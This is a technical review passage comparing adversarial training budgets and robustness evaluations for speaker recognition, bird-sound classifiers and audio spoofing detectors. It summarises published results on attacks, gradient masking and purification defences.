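Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) compared defences for speaker recognition and varied the training budget on the waveform from 0.0001 to 0.1. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, this range corresponds to SNRs from 54 dB down to −6 dB, where the perturbation has twice the amplitude of the speech. Their network identifies which of 40 people is speaking, and without adversarial training it got every clean test recording right.

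Training used the same network, data and starting weights at every budget. The starting weights came from a network trained to distinguish 6,114 other speakers without adversarial examples. PGD training used ten steps, each a fifth of the budget. The table gives accuracies in per cent under white-box attacks, with the test attack and its budget in each column heading.

| Training | Clean | PGD 0.0001 | PGD 0.001 | PGD 0.01 | FGSM 0.01 | FGSM 0.1 |
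|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| PGD, 0.0001 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 55.9 | 0.8 | 58.1 | 48.3 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.3 | 19.8 | 77.8 | 32.3 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 39.2 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| PGD, random up to 0.01 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| FGSM, 0.0001 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 45.9 | 0.3 | 63.7 | 53.9 |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 80.9 | 7.2 | 80.9 | 49.2 |
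| FGSM, 0.01 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 30.6 | 95.8 | 74.7 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 36.1 | 22.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
| FGSM, random up to 0.01 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 77.0 | 24.5 | 89.5 | 63.6 |
| FGSM, random up to 0.1 | 72.8 | 69.8 | 50.9 | 22.0 | 92.0 | 94.1 |

PGD training at 0.001 worked well against attacks up to the same size. It raised accuracy under an attack of 0.001 from 2.3% to 90.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Against an attack ten times larger, accuracy was only 19.8%. Training at 0.01 raised that to 39.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 70.9%, a loss that Joshi and colleagues call unacceptable.

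The larger training budget also gave less protection against the smaller attack. Under PGD at 0.001, the network trained at 0.01 had an accuracy of 66.9%, 23 points lower than the network trained at 0.001. The attack lowered the 0.01 network's accuracy by only four points, so it already made nearly all of these errors on clean speech. Among the three fixed PGD training budgets, the one equal to the attack budget gave the highest accuracy at every attack size, although at 0.0001 the lead was under one point.

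Clean error rose from 2.8% to 29.1% as the training budget grew from 0.001 to 0.01, and the sweep included no fixed budget in between. A budget of 0.003 might keep most of the clean accuracy and still help against attacks larger than 0.001, or clean accuracy might start to fall just above 0.001. A sweep in tenfold steps is too coarse to find the best budget.

PGD training did not converge at budgets above 0.01. Starting from clean weights may have contributed, as in the image experiments of Shaeiri and colleagues. The poor result at 0.01 may also be partly a training failure and not entirely a trade-off for robustness, but Joshi and colleagues do not report accuracy on the training recordings, which would help to distinguish the two.

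### One-step training at large budgets

FGSM training did run at a budget of 0.1, but the resulting network was right on only 46.4% of clean recordings, compared with 96.1% of those attacked with FGSM at 0.1. Joshi and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the adversarial examples. FGSM training at 0.01 produced the same pattern, with accuracies of 95.8% under FGSM at 0.01 and 71.9% on clean speech. Networks would behave this way if they had learned to infer the true label from the FGSM perturbation, which clean recordings lack.

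The PGD results for the network trained at 0.1 are no better evidence of robustness. Its accuracy rose from 22.2% to 37.5% and then 42.2% as the attack budget grew from 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker with either of the larger budgets could reuse every perturbation that worked at 0.01, so the network's accuracy against the best attack at those budgets is at most 22.2%. The higher figures mean that PGD missed perturbations that would have fooled the network.

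Accuracy under FGSM was an equally poor measure of the undefended network's robustness. The network kept 93.4% accuracy under FGSM at 0.1 but scored 0% under PGD at 0.01. Every PGD-trained network scored lower than the undefended one under FGSM at 0.01, so choosing a training budget by that test would have meant rejecting PGD training altogether.

*SORA* reports a related failure on images, in which clean accuracy rises instead of falling. Increasing the training budget from 12/255 to 16/255 with MultiGrad raised clean accuracy from 73.5% to 74.9%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 36.7% to zero. N-FGSM still had 29.2% accuracy under PGD at 16/255, so the budget at which training fails depends on the method.

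### Drawing the budget at random

Joshi and colleagues also drew a new budget for every training update, uniformly between almost zero and a maximum. For PGD with a maximum of 0.01, this gave almost the same accuracy under the largest PGD attack in the table as a fixed budget of 0.01 (39.4% and 39.2%). Clean accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with the fixed budget, and accuracy under PGD at 0.001 was 5.8 points higher.

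For FGSM with the same maximum, random budgets raised clean accuracy by 17 points but lowered accuracy under PGD at 0.01 by six points. The network trained with random FGSM budgets up to 0.1 still overfit, scoring 94.1% under FGSM at 0.1 but only 22.0% under PGD at 0.01.

A budget drawn uniformly between zero and 0.01 averages 0.005, so random budgets also halve the typical perturbation. Joshi and colleagues did not train at a fixed 0.005, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from varying the budget or only from making it smaller.

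These results are a weak guide to choosing a budget for a spoofing detector. Speaker identity affects pitch and timbre throughout a recording, while the traces of a good synthesiser may be much fainter, so a budget that worsens performance by 2.8 points here could worsen a spoofing detector's performance by more. The results also come from only one network design and a small set of speakers.

### A bird-sound study in which clean performance improved

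*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* found that adversarial training did not worsen performance on clean recordings at any of five budgets. The models identify bird species. They are trained on recordings aimed at a single bird and tested on long recordings from fixed microphones, which contain background noise and overlapping calls. The perturbations apply to a standardised spectrogram, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

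The study compared the budgets on one validation site, with the same data and the same two networks. The score is the mean average precision over species, from 0 to 1. These results are for perturbations that maximise the classification loss.

| Network | No adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
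| AudioProtoPNet | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

For ConvNeXt, the medium budget of 0.1 was best, raising the score from 0.47 to 0.56, but a budget of 0.001 gave two thirds of that gain. Changing the budget changed the score by only 0.03 for either network. The training method, a variant of TRADES, also perturbs the network's weights, which ordinary training does not do, so weight perturbation could explain much of the improvement.

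On seven other sites, the same method with a budget of 0.1 raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. The gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training data, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, which could easily arise by chance with seven sites.

The study attacked only models trained at 0.1, so it does not show how attacked error changes with the training budget. These models were trained with a one-step attack, and they lost practically all of their performance under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.05, half the training budget. The improvement on clean recordings therefore did not depend on robustness at anything near the training budget.

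It is unclear whether spoofing detectors would benefit in the same way. The ordinary bird model had a lot of room for improvement, as spoofing detectors do on In-the-Wild but not on ASVspoof 2019. But on In-the-Wild, filter training raised XLSR-AASIST's clean EER at all three of Alavi's budgets. Bird species also differ in large, audible ways that a small perturbation cannot hide, while the traces of synthesis may well be small enough for it to hide. The bird-sound researchers warn that the best settings may not transfer to other kinds of audio.

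### Spectral budgets for spoofing detectors

Zhang and colleagues varied the training budget and the weight of the adversarial loss for F-SAT, which perturbs only the high frequencies. They trained the augmented RawNet3 on a tenth of their data, about 130,000 recordings. A budget of 0.01 on the spectral magnitudes gave a better combination of clean and attacked accuracy than smaller or larger budgets.

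The best weight for the adversarial loss was 0.1. Raising it could reduce clean accuracy without consistently improving robustness, and lowering it could weaken robustness without reliably improving clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report these results only as curves, so the size of the drops is hard to judge.

The final F-SAT model used a budget of 0.005, half the best value in the sweep, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the change. The amount of data is one possible reason. In the linear model of a detector that learns chance patterns, the best budget for clean accuracy is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings. Ten times as much data would therefore reduce it from 0.01 to about 0.003. That model ignores robustness, so it supports a smaller budget for the full dataset but not any particular value.

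The step size also complicates the comparison. The final model's two steps could change a magnitude by at most 0.004, so budgets of 0.005 and 0.01 would have produced the same perturbations if the sweep had used those steps. For budgets in this range to produce different perturbations, the sweep must have used larger steps or more of them, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which.

Even the effective limit of 0.004 is four times the attacker's budget of 0.001 in the main spectral tests. In the speaker recognition sweep, by contrast, training at ten times the attack budget was harmful. F-SAT gives the adversarial loss a small weight and is restricted to high frequencies, which may allow a larger budget with little increase in clean error. A budget that suits F-SAT could therefore be too large for a method that weights clean and adversarial loss equally.

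Cui and colleagues trained their Whisper-based detector at a single budget of 0.01 and avoided what they call expensive parameter sweeps. Their comparison of different numbers of PGD steps may still amount to a sweep of the budget. If the step size stayed at 0.002 and each attack started from the original spectrogram, one step could change a value by at most 0.002, three steps by 0.006, and five by the full 0.01. On this reading, clean error was slightly lower at an effective budget of 0.01 than without perturbations. There are no matching figures for error under attack.

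### Filter budgets of 0.25, 1 and 4

Alavi's sweep is the only one of these that tests a spoofing detector and has a full table of clean and attacked error. The budget limits the energy of the worst-case filters used in training. The detector (XLSR-AASIST), the training data, and the number and length of the filters stayed the same, as did the test attack, which had no energy limit. The table gives EERs on ASVspoof 2019 LA in per cent, averaged over five seeds, with and without the consistency term.

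| Training budget | Clean, with term | Attacked, with term | Clean, without term | Attacked, without term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter training | 0.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Filter training with a budget of 0.25 raised clean error by one point and lowered attacked error by nine points compared with no filter training. With the consistency term, increasing the budget further to 4 raised both errors. Clean error was also highest at a budget of 4 on ASVspoof 2021 LA, unseen codecs and In-the-Wild. On In-the-Wild, it was 14.8%, compared with 13.4% and 12.8% at the smaller budgets.

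The evidence for the rise in clean error is stronger than for the rise in attacked error. At a budget of 4, attacked error had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across seeds and differed from the smallest budget by only 2.0 points. With five seeds per budget, chance could produce a 2.0-point difference.

Without the consistency term, attacked error fell as the budget grew, as expected from the trade-off argument, but clean error was highest at the middle budget. The standard deviations of attacked error here are 3 to 5 points, so the order of the three budgets is again uncertain. The best filter budget may depend on whether training includes the consistency term.

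A training budget for filters does not have to cover the strongest filter the attacker can use. The test attack starts at about four times the smallest training budget, 0.25, and can grow from there. With the consistency term, training at 0.25 still gave the lowest average error under attack. In the second preregistered study, worst-case filters also had about the same advantage over random ones on In-the-Wild at both budgets, 8.3 points at 0.25 and 7.7 points at 1.

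### How validation selected the largest filter budget

Both of Alavi's preregistered studies compared worst-case filters with random ones. In the first, Alavi used validation data to choose the energy budget separately for each method, based on the average of the EER on compressed recordings and the EER under a Malafide attack on development fakes. The chosen budgets were 4 for worst-case filters and 1 for random filters.

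Training with worst-case filters did no better than training with random ones. The main measure was the average EER over the Malafide attack on ASVspoof 2019 LA and clean tests on ASVspoof 2021 LA, unseen codecs and In-the-Wild. This average was 6.8% for worst-case filters and 5.9% for random ones, a difference of 0.9 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.5). Error under attack was almost equal, at 6.9% and 6.7%. Compared with the standard detector, worst-case training at this budget halved error under attack but raised clean error by 1.1 to 3.8 points, depending on the test set, and the overall average barely changed.

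With a budget of 1, worst-case filters would have averaged 5.6%, slightly below the result for random filters. The choice of budget therefore changes which method has the lower figure, but neither difference is large enough to show which method is better.

Alavi suggests that the validation fakes were too familiar because they came from the spoofing systems used in training, while the test fakes came from other systems. In the later validation study, for example, detectors trained at budgets of 4 and 1 had attacked EERs of 3.2% and 9.5% on development fakes from the six training systems, but the larger budget was slightly worse on the test set.

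With the usual choice of checkpoint, a budget of 4 gave lower clean and attacked error than a budget of 1 on unfamiliar systems from ASVspoof 5, the reverse of the result on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The clean EER was 11.0% with a budget of 4 and 13.0% with a budget of 1, and the attacked EER was 22.9% and 31.7% respectively.

Checkpoint selection may explain part of this reversal. The usual rule selected epoch 4.3 on average for the larger budget and 7.0 for the smaller one, and earlier checkpoints generally did much better on these unfamiliar systems. The larger budget may therefore have done better because its checkpoints were earlier, not because the budget itself was better. Alavi does not report results for a budget of 4 under the new checkpoint rule, which would help separate the two effects. The results do not establish which filter budget is best.

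### The curves side by side

The budget values are not comparable between rows because they limit different quantities. Speaker recognition has two rows to show the effect of the attack budget.

| Sweep | Training budgets | Clean result | Attacked result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, PGD training, attack of 0.001 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | error 1.2, 2.8, 29.1% | error 44.1, 9.7, 33.1% | clean cost for robustness, then loss on both |
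| Joshi and colleagues, PGD training, attack of 0.01 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | error 1.2, 2.8, 29.1% | error 99.2, 80.2, 60.8% | clean cost for robustness |
| Bird-sound study, ConvNeXt | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | score 0.53, 0.53, 0.55, 0.56, 0.54 | tested only at 0.1 | best middle value |
| Zhang and colleagues, F-SAT | several, best at 0.01 | curves only | curves only | best middle value |
| Alavi, filters with consistency term | 0.25, 1, 4 | EER 1.5, 1.4, 2.6% | EER 4.9, 5.3, 6.9% | loss on both at the largest budget |

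The three patterns may be parts of one curve. As the budget grows from zero, attacked error at first falls, while clean error rises slightly or even falls. Further increases protect against larger attacks but raise clean error. Beyond some point, the detector makes so many errors on clean speech, or trains so badly, that attacked error rises too. A sweep that covers only part of this range shows only one or two of the patterns.

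The two rows for speaker recognition describe the same networks. Increasing the training budget from 0.001 to 0.01 made them perform worse against the smaller attack but protected them against the larger one, though with substantial drawbacks. Whether a training budget is too large therefore depends on which attack it is meant to stop.

### Choosing a training budget

The failures in these sweeps suggest a procedure for a new detector.

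1. Decide which attacks the detector should resist, in which representation and up to what size. It helps to set the size relative to the speech, as *TransferBreaker* does for speech recognition. Its attacks keep every sample of the perturbation below the RMS of the recording divided by 22.4, which guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB. The limit is 0.0022 for speech with an RMS of 0.05 and 0.00045 for speech with an RMS of 0.01.
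2. Include a standard detector in the sweep, as the budget of zero, and choose its checkpoint as carefully as the others. Otherwise a gain from a better checkpoint can look like a gain from adversarial training.
3. Try budgets on both sides of the attack budget, in steps of two or three instead of ten. Scale the attack's step size so that the perturbations can reach each budget, and keep the loss weights and the number of steps constant. Include a run with random budgets, and start the largest budgets from weights trained at smaller ones.
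4. Measure clean error and error under a fixed multi-step attack on spoofing systems absent from training, over several seeds. Alavi's results on two datasets disagreed, so one set of unfamiliar systems may not be enough.
5. Look for signs of failed training. These include higher accuracy on attacked than on clean speech, attacked error that falls as the attack budget grows, and high error on attacked training recordings.
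6. Discard any budget that is worse than another on both clean and attacked speech. Choose among the rest according to how often attacks are likely and how much harm they do, and measure the final choice on data that played no part in the selection.

The speaker recognition figures show how the last choice works. If a share q of recordings faces the attack and all errors are equally harmful, then

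expected error = (1 − q) · clean error + q · attacked error

For PGD attacks of size 0.001, the undefended network has the lowest expected error if fewer than about 2.2% of recordings are attacked. Training at 0.0001 is best between 2.2% and 4.4%, and training at 0.001 is best above that. Training at 0.01 is never best, because it has higher clean and attacked error than training at 0.001.

For attacks of size 0.01, the undefended network is best when up to about 12% of recordings are attacked. Training at 0.001 is best from there up to about 53%, even though it stops only a fifth of the attacks. Training with random budgets up to 0.01 gives a clean error of 24.5%, so it is worthwhile only when more than about 53% of recordings are attacked.

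A spoofing detector's clean and attacked EERs come from different thresholds, so the operator should fix one threshold on clean speech and put the resulting error rates into the formula, with separate weights for rejected real callers and accepted fakes. If only fakes carry perturbations, q is the share of fakes that are attacked, and an attack does not change the rate at which real speech is rejected.

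## Whether the robustness gains hold against stronger and different attacks

An operator who weighs clean error against error under attack needs to know how high the error under attack could get. Published figures come from particular attacks, which may have missed more harmful changes or may not resemble a real attacker's. When Zhang and colleagues ran their attack for more steps, F-SAT's error more than doubled, although its lead over the detector without adversarial training grew. Other attacks, such as speech synthesis trained to evade detectors, are not limited by a norm budget, so robustness within such a budget is weak evidence of robustness to them.

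### What a robustness claim should state

The error under any one attack is only a lower bound on the error that the best attack could cause. A robustness claim therefore needs four details:

- **The attack and its goal.** This includes whether the attacker alters fakes, real speech or both.
- **The budget.** The claim should give its size, norm and representation, or another limit if the attack has no norm budget.
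- **The attacker's knowledge.** The attacker may know the detector's weights, only its design, or neither, and may or may not know about the defence.
- **The attacker's effort.** For PGD, this means the number of steps and starting points.

Zhang and colleagues' main waveform test used white-box PGD on both real and fake speech, with a maximum perturbation of 0.0001, two steps and one starting point. Changing any of these settings could give a very different result.

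Some attackers want a detector to reject real speech, for instance to discredit an authentic recording, and a test that attacks only fakes would miss these failures. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) searched for sequences of everyday audio processing that changed the verdict of a commercial detector made by their employer, Resemble AI. The 100 sequences with the largest effects all made real speech look fake. Adding artificial reverberation and then compressing the audio with the Opus codec moved one real recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search used only four real and four fake recordings, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

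The EER can also understate an attack's success, because it does not measure errors at a fixed threshold. When Kayhan and Yan attacked RawGAT-ST with C&W, 97.9% of the fakes got past the detector's threshold, but the EER rose to only 20.7%. Most of the attacked fakes scored just high enough to pass, but still below most real speech.

### Gradient masking and how to check for it

A toy example shows how gradient masking can make a weak detector look robust. Suppose a detector reads one number, rounds it to the nearest 0.1, multiplies the result by 5 and accepts a recording if the score is at least 1.4. A fake with the value 0.24 rounds to 0.2 and scores 1.0, so the detector rejects it. Slight changes to the input don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

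The detector is still easy to fool. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can raise the input to 0.34, which rounds to 0.3 and scores 1.5. An adaptive attacker can find this change by computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The gradient is then 5, so FGSM raises the input.

Adversarial training does not add a rounding step, but it can produce a loss surface that misleads short attacks, as in catastrophic overfitting. Several comparisons can reveal the problem:

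1. A multi-step attack should do at least as much harm as FGSM with the same budget.
2. Error should not fall when the attack gets a larger budget, and a very large budget should let almost every attack succeed.
3. A white-box attack should do at least as much harm as one transferred from another model.
4. Random search, or a search that uses only the detector's scores, should not find many harmful changes that the gradient attack missed.

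All 12 of Alavi's filter-trained configurations passed the third check. Their average EER was 0.6 to 4.6 points higher under filters optimised directly against them than under transferred ones. Passing doesn't rule out masking, because a different source model might produce more harmful filters, as AASIST did for RawNet2 in the Malafide study.

Zhang and colleagues' two-step waveform attack raised plain RawNet3's accuracy on real speech from 96.1% to 97.9%. The attack was clearly too weak on real speech, since leaving every recording unchanged would have caused more errors. With five steps, accuracy fell to 90.6%.

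### More attack steps

Comparing two steps with five also shows how much of F-SAT's robustness depended on a weak attack. The table gives percentage accuracy on real and fake speech under white-box PGD with one starting point. The baseline is RawNet3 with the same random augmentation but no adversarial training.

| Attack | Steps | Augmentation only | Augmentation and F-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6 / 94.7 | 97.5 / 96.4 |
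| Waveform | 2 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 90.2 / 88.0 |
| Waveform | 5 | 34.4 / 42.4 | 66.7 / 80.9 |
| Spectrum, 0–8 kHz | 2 | 38.5 / 42.9 | 87.0 / 86.3 |
| Spectrum, 0–8 kHz | 5 | 7.5 / 14.9 | 63.8 / 69.4 |
| Spectrum, 4–8 kHz | 2 | 72.9 / 61.3 | 96.7 / 94.6 |
| Spectrum, 4–8 kHz | 5 | 35.4 / 36.3 | 96.2 / 93.4 |

When the waveform attack took five steps instead of two, F-SAT's average error over the two classes rose from 10.9% to 26.2%. The same change to the full-band spectral attack raised it from 13.4% to 33.4%. Part of the increase comes from larger perturbations, since two steps can reach only 80% of the maximum allowed size and five can reach the maximum.

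The extra steps raised the comparison detector's average error under the waveform attack even more, from 29.6% to 61.6%, so F-SAT's advantage grew from about 19 to 35 points. However, the two-step results greatly overstated how well the detector trained with F-SAT works under attack.

F-SAT's accuracy hardly fell when the attacker stayed within 4–8 kHz, the band that F-SAT perturbs in training. It fell sharply only when the attacker could also change lower frequencies. With five steps, F-SAT's average accuracy over the four frequency ranges that Zhang and colleagues attacked is 84.8% on real speech and 85.2% on fakes, compared with 63.8% and 69.4% under the full-band attack. An attacker who can choose the frequencies would choose the full band, so the full-band result is the better measure of robustness.

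A second random starting point lowered F-SAT's white-box accuracies by at most 1.3 points, much less than the additional steps did. Zhang and colleagues tested no more than five steps, so accuracy might fall further with more. A convincing test would keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling.

Alavi reran the filter attack with 4,500 steps instead of 1,500 for two of the training seeds. The EER rose from 32.3% to 36.1% for detectors trained on worst-case filters, and from 38.8% to 41.8% for those trained on random ones. The advantage of worst-case filters shrank only slightly, from 6.5 to 5.7 points. The shorter attack therefore underestimated the error of both methods but gave a fair comparison between them. Alavi describes the 1,500-step attack as not fully converged, and the longer run does not show whether 4,500 steps are enough.

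The step counts of the two attacks are not comparable, because PGD repeats its steps for every recording and the filter attack does not. A longer filter attack adds very little computation per recording if the attacker reuses the filter many times.

### Attacks transferred from other models

Zhang and colleagues also computed attacks on a RawNet3 with different weights and on a completely different model. The table gives the results for five steps and one starting point, in the same format.

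| Attack | Source model | Augmentation only | Augmentation and F-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | RawNet3, other weights | 43.7 / 52.4 | 74.4 / 84.0 |
| Waveform | different model | 98.9 / 92.1 | 98.7 / 96.3 |
| Spectrum, 0–8 kHz | RawNet3, other weights | 14.9 / 27.6 | 72.7 / 74.6 |
| Spectrum, 0–8 kHz | different model | 98.9 / 85.3 | 98.7 / 96.8 |

Keeping the weights secret gave little protection if the attacker knew the architecture. Attacks generated on another RawNet3 model did almost as much damage as white-box attacks, even to the F-SAT detector.

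Attacks from a different model had practically no effect on the detector trained with F-SAT, and little effect on the one trained without it. F-SAT improved accuracy on fakes by 4.2 points under the waveform attack and 11.5 points under the spectral attack, compared with 1.7 points on clean speech. As in Kawa and colleagues' transfer tests, adversarial training helped less when the attack was already weak.

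These results come from a single source model, which may have been a poor substitute for RawNet3. An attacker could compute perturbations that work on several models at once, and these might transfer better.

### Training on several attacks and testing on new data

Protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. On the In-the-Wild dataset, for example, Alavi's noise training made the detector more vulnerable to filters. Training on many kinds of attack might protect against more of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, a 2025 benchmark, tested 12 detectors on five datasets under eight types of attack. Four use gradients (FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool), and the others are pitch shifting, median filtering, random noise and coarser quantisation.

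The six waveform detectors had an average EER of 30% on clean recordings, between 42% and 47% under the four attacks that do not use gradients, and 87% under PGD. The figures for the six spectral detectors are unreliable because, on ASVspoof 5, each has exactly the same EER under all four gradient attacks, which is implausible for attacks that work so differently.

The benchmark then trained four of the better detectors on adversarial examples with randomly chosen settings. Afterwards, the average EER under attack was 28% for the two waveform detectors and 18% for the two spectral ones, FFD and CORE. EERs differed widely between datasets, as shown here in per cent for the spectral detectors.

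| Dataset | Used in training | FFD, clean before | FFD, attacked after | CORE, clean before | CORE, attacked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | yes | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| ASVspoof 2021 | yes | 25 | 11 | 26 | 12 |
| CodecFake | yes | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| ASVspoof 5 | no | 40 | 42 | 40 | 45 |
| WaveFake | no | 4 | 25 | 8 | 30 |

After adversarial training, the detectors had lower error on attacked speech from ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake than they had on clean speech before it. The training may have improved their general performance on these datasets, or they may have learned to recognise traces of the attacks. On WaveFake, which was not used in training, their error under attack was about four to six times their error on clean speech before adversarial training.

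The benchmark does not report clean error after adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of the WaveFake error comes from the attacks. It also averages over attack types and does not specify whether the test attacks targeted the retrained detectors. If they targeted the original detectors, the results measure only robustness to transferred attacks. The table is therefore a reason to test on unfamiliar data, but not good evidence of white-box robustness.

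*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* studies the effect of unfamiliar data more systematically, but for visual deepfakes of faces. It trained five detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested them on that dataset and a second one, Celeb-DF-V2. In each adversarial training run, 20% of the training examples were adversarial. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the FGSM, PGD and FPBA attacks. FPBA also targets frequency patterns.

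| Adversarial training | Same dataset, attack from same architecture | Same dataset, other architectures | New dataset, same architecture | New dataset, other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, from all five detectors | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Training on more attacks and more source models helped a lot on the familiar dataset, but on the new dataset all three methods in the table did slightly worse than no adversarial training. The errors under attack there include images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack. However, adversarial training did not worsen clean performance on the new dataset, and it slightly improved the detectors' ability to rank real and fake images.

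The benchmark also left one attack out of training at a time. On the familiar dataset, training on FGSM and FPBA reduced PGD's success rate from 99.6% to 29.7%, so the protection carried over to an attack not used in training. On the new dataset, the same training raised PGD's success rate from 65.1% to 68.1% when the attack came from the same architecture, and from 66.7% to 72.9% when it came from others.

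Even the 1.1% in the table is a transfer result. The benchmark computed all its test attacks on the original detectors, and attacks computed on the adversarially trained weights could succeed far more often. Images also differ from speech, so the percentages are weak evidence about spoofing detectors. Still, a developer can avoid the same mistake by changing the dataset and the attack together in one test and computing that attack on the final weights.

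### Speech synthesis trained against detectors

An attacker who controls the speech synthesiser does not need to start from a finished recording. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained a vocoder to produce speech that detectors accept as real. They started from an existing vocoder, BigVGAN, and added a term to its usual training loss:

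total loss = vocoder loss + 0.05 · detector loss for the label "real"

The vocoder loss keeps the speech sounding natural, and the detector loss falls as the detector becomes more confident that the speech is real. Training changes only the vocoder's weights. After training, the system produces speech as quickly as before and needs no access to the detector. The table gives EERs in per cent. Training the vocoder did not involve AASIST.

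| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.1 | 38.3 | 21.1 |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9 | 43.3 | 23.3 |

The attack transferred well to other detectors. Training against RawNet2 alone raised TSSD's error almost as much as RawNet2's own, and raised AASIST's from under 1% to 21%. In a listening test, 20 experts rated speech from the two new vocoders as more realistic than speech from the original.

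Some of this effect may come from the additional training rather than from the detector loss. The detectors had seen fakes only from the original vocoder, so any substantial change to it might have made the new fakes harder to recognise. Comparing the results with those from a vocoder given the same additional training but no detector loss would separate the two explanations, but Cui, Salvi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

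A norm budget describes this attack poorly because the new waveform has no original to stay close to. Two vocoders can produce the same sentence with nearly the same sound but very different samples. As with filters, a waveform budget large enough to cover such differences would also allow loud noise.

None of the three detectors was adversarially trained, so the experiment did not test whether adversarial training fails against this attack. It does show that testing robustness only within a small norm ball misses an important threat. A developer could add speech from the new vocoders to the training data, but the attacker could then train another vocoder against the updated detector.

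Generative networks can also alter finished fakes. In *SHIELD*, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained three such networks to mislead detectors while keeping the output close to the original recording. On In-the-Wild, the networks lowered the tested detectors' average accuracy from 99.4% to 38.5%. A detector that resists one network may fail completely against another. On HalfTruth, a dataset of partly faked recordings, a ResNet detector had an accuracy of 99.9% under one network, 17.5% under another and 0.02% under the third.

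For attacks like these, limits on intelligibility and voice similarity are more useful than a limit on the perturbation's norm. Müller and colleagues accept an altered recording only if a speech recogniser's word error rate is below 15% and the similarity between speaker embeddings is above 0.80. Such limits can apply equally to filters, codecs and new vocoders. Listeners may still hear a difference, but an attacker may only need to preserve the words and the voice.

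### Purifying recordings instead of retraining the detector

Some defences leave the detector's weights unchanged and process each recording before scoring it. Kayhan and Yan clean recordings with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. Their method converts the recording into a spectrogram and adds random noise, and the model then reconstructs the spectrogram. The added noise masks small adversarial changes, and the reconstruction ideally restores the speech without them.

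To decide which recordings need strong purification, they measure how far a light version lowers the detector's score:

score gap = score of the original recording − score of the lightly purified recording

An attacked fake scores high because of the perturbation, so even light purification tends to lower its score. Light purification usually changes the scores of clean recordings only slightly, and Kayhan and Yan use the size of that change to set the threshold for strong purification.

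Kayhan and Yan tested the method on 600 real and 600 fake recordings from ASVspoof 2019 LA. The L∞ attack had a waveform budget of 0.005, 50 times that in Zhang and colleagues' tests. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, this corresponds to an SNR of about 20 dB. The table gives EERs in per cent. The last row comes from a smaller test, with 120 real and 120 fake recordings, in which the attacker knew about the defence.

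| Test | AASIST, undefended | AASIST, purified | RawGAT-ST, undefended | RawGAT-ST, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| PGD, L∞ | 61.9 | 4.3 | 21.0 | 4.3 |
| PGD, L2 | 49.4 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 4.6 |
| C&W | 46.5 | 2.1 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive PGD, L∞ | 64.2 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 |

When attackers did not account for the defence, purification removed most of the error caused by the attacks and added less than a percentage point of error on clean speech. It worked less well for a third detector, Res-TSSDNet, whose EER under the L∞ attack fell from 57.5% to 19.4%. Kayhan and Yan chose the purification settings using the same three attacks on separate recordings, so a different attack might do more harm.

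The adaptive attack raised the EER on AASIST to 25.0%, about six times the EER under the ordinary attack. Most of the perturbations kept the score gap just below the threshold that triggers the strong purification. The method flagged more than 90% of ordinary adversarial examples but only about a third of the adaptive ones. Purification still made the attack much less successful than it was with no defence.

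Rounding the waveform to fewer levels did better than purification on AASIST under adaptive attack, with an EER of 16.7%, but it raised clean error to 3.3%. The two defences differed by about ten fakes out of 120, too few to rank them with confidence. On RawGAT-ST, purification had the lower error.

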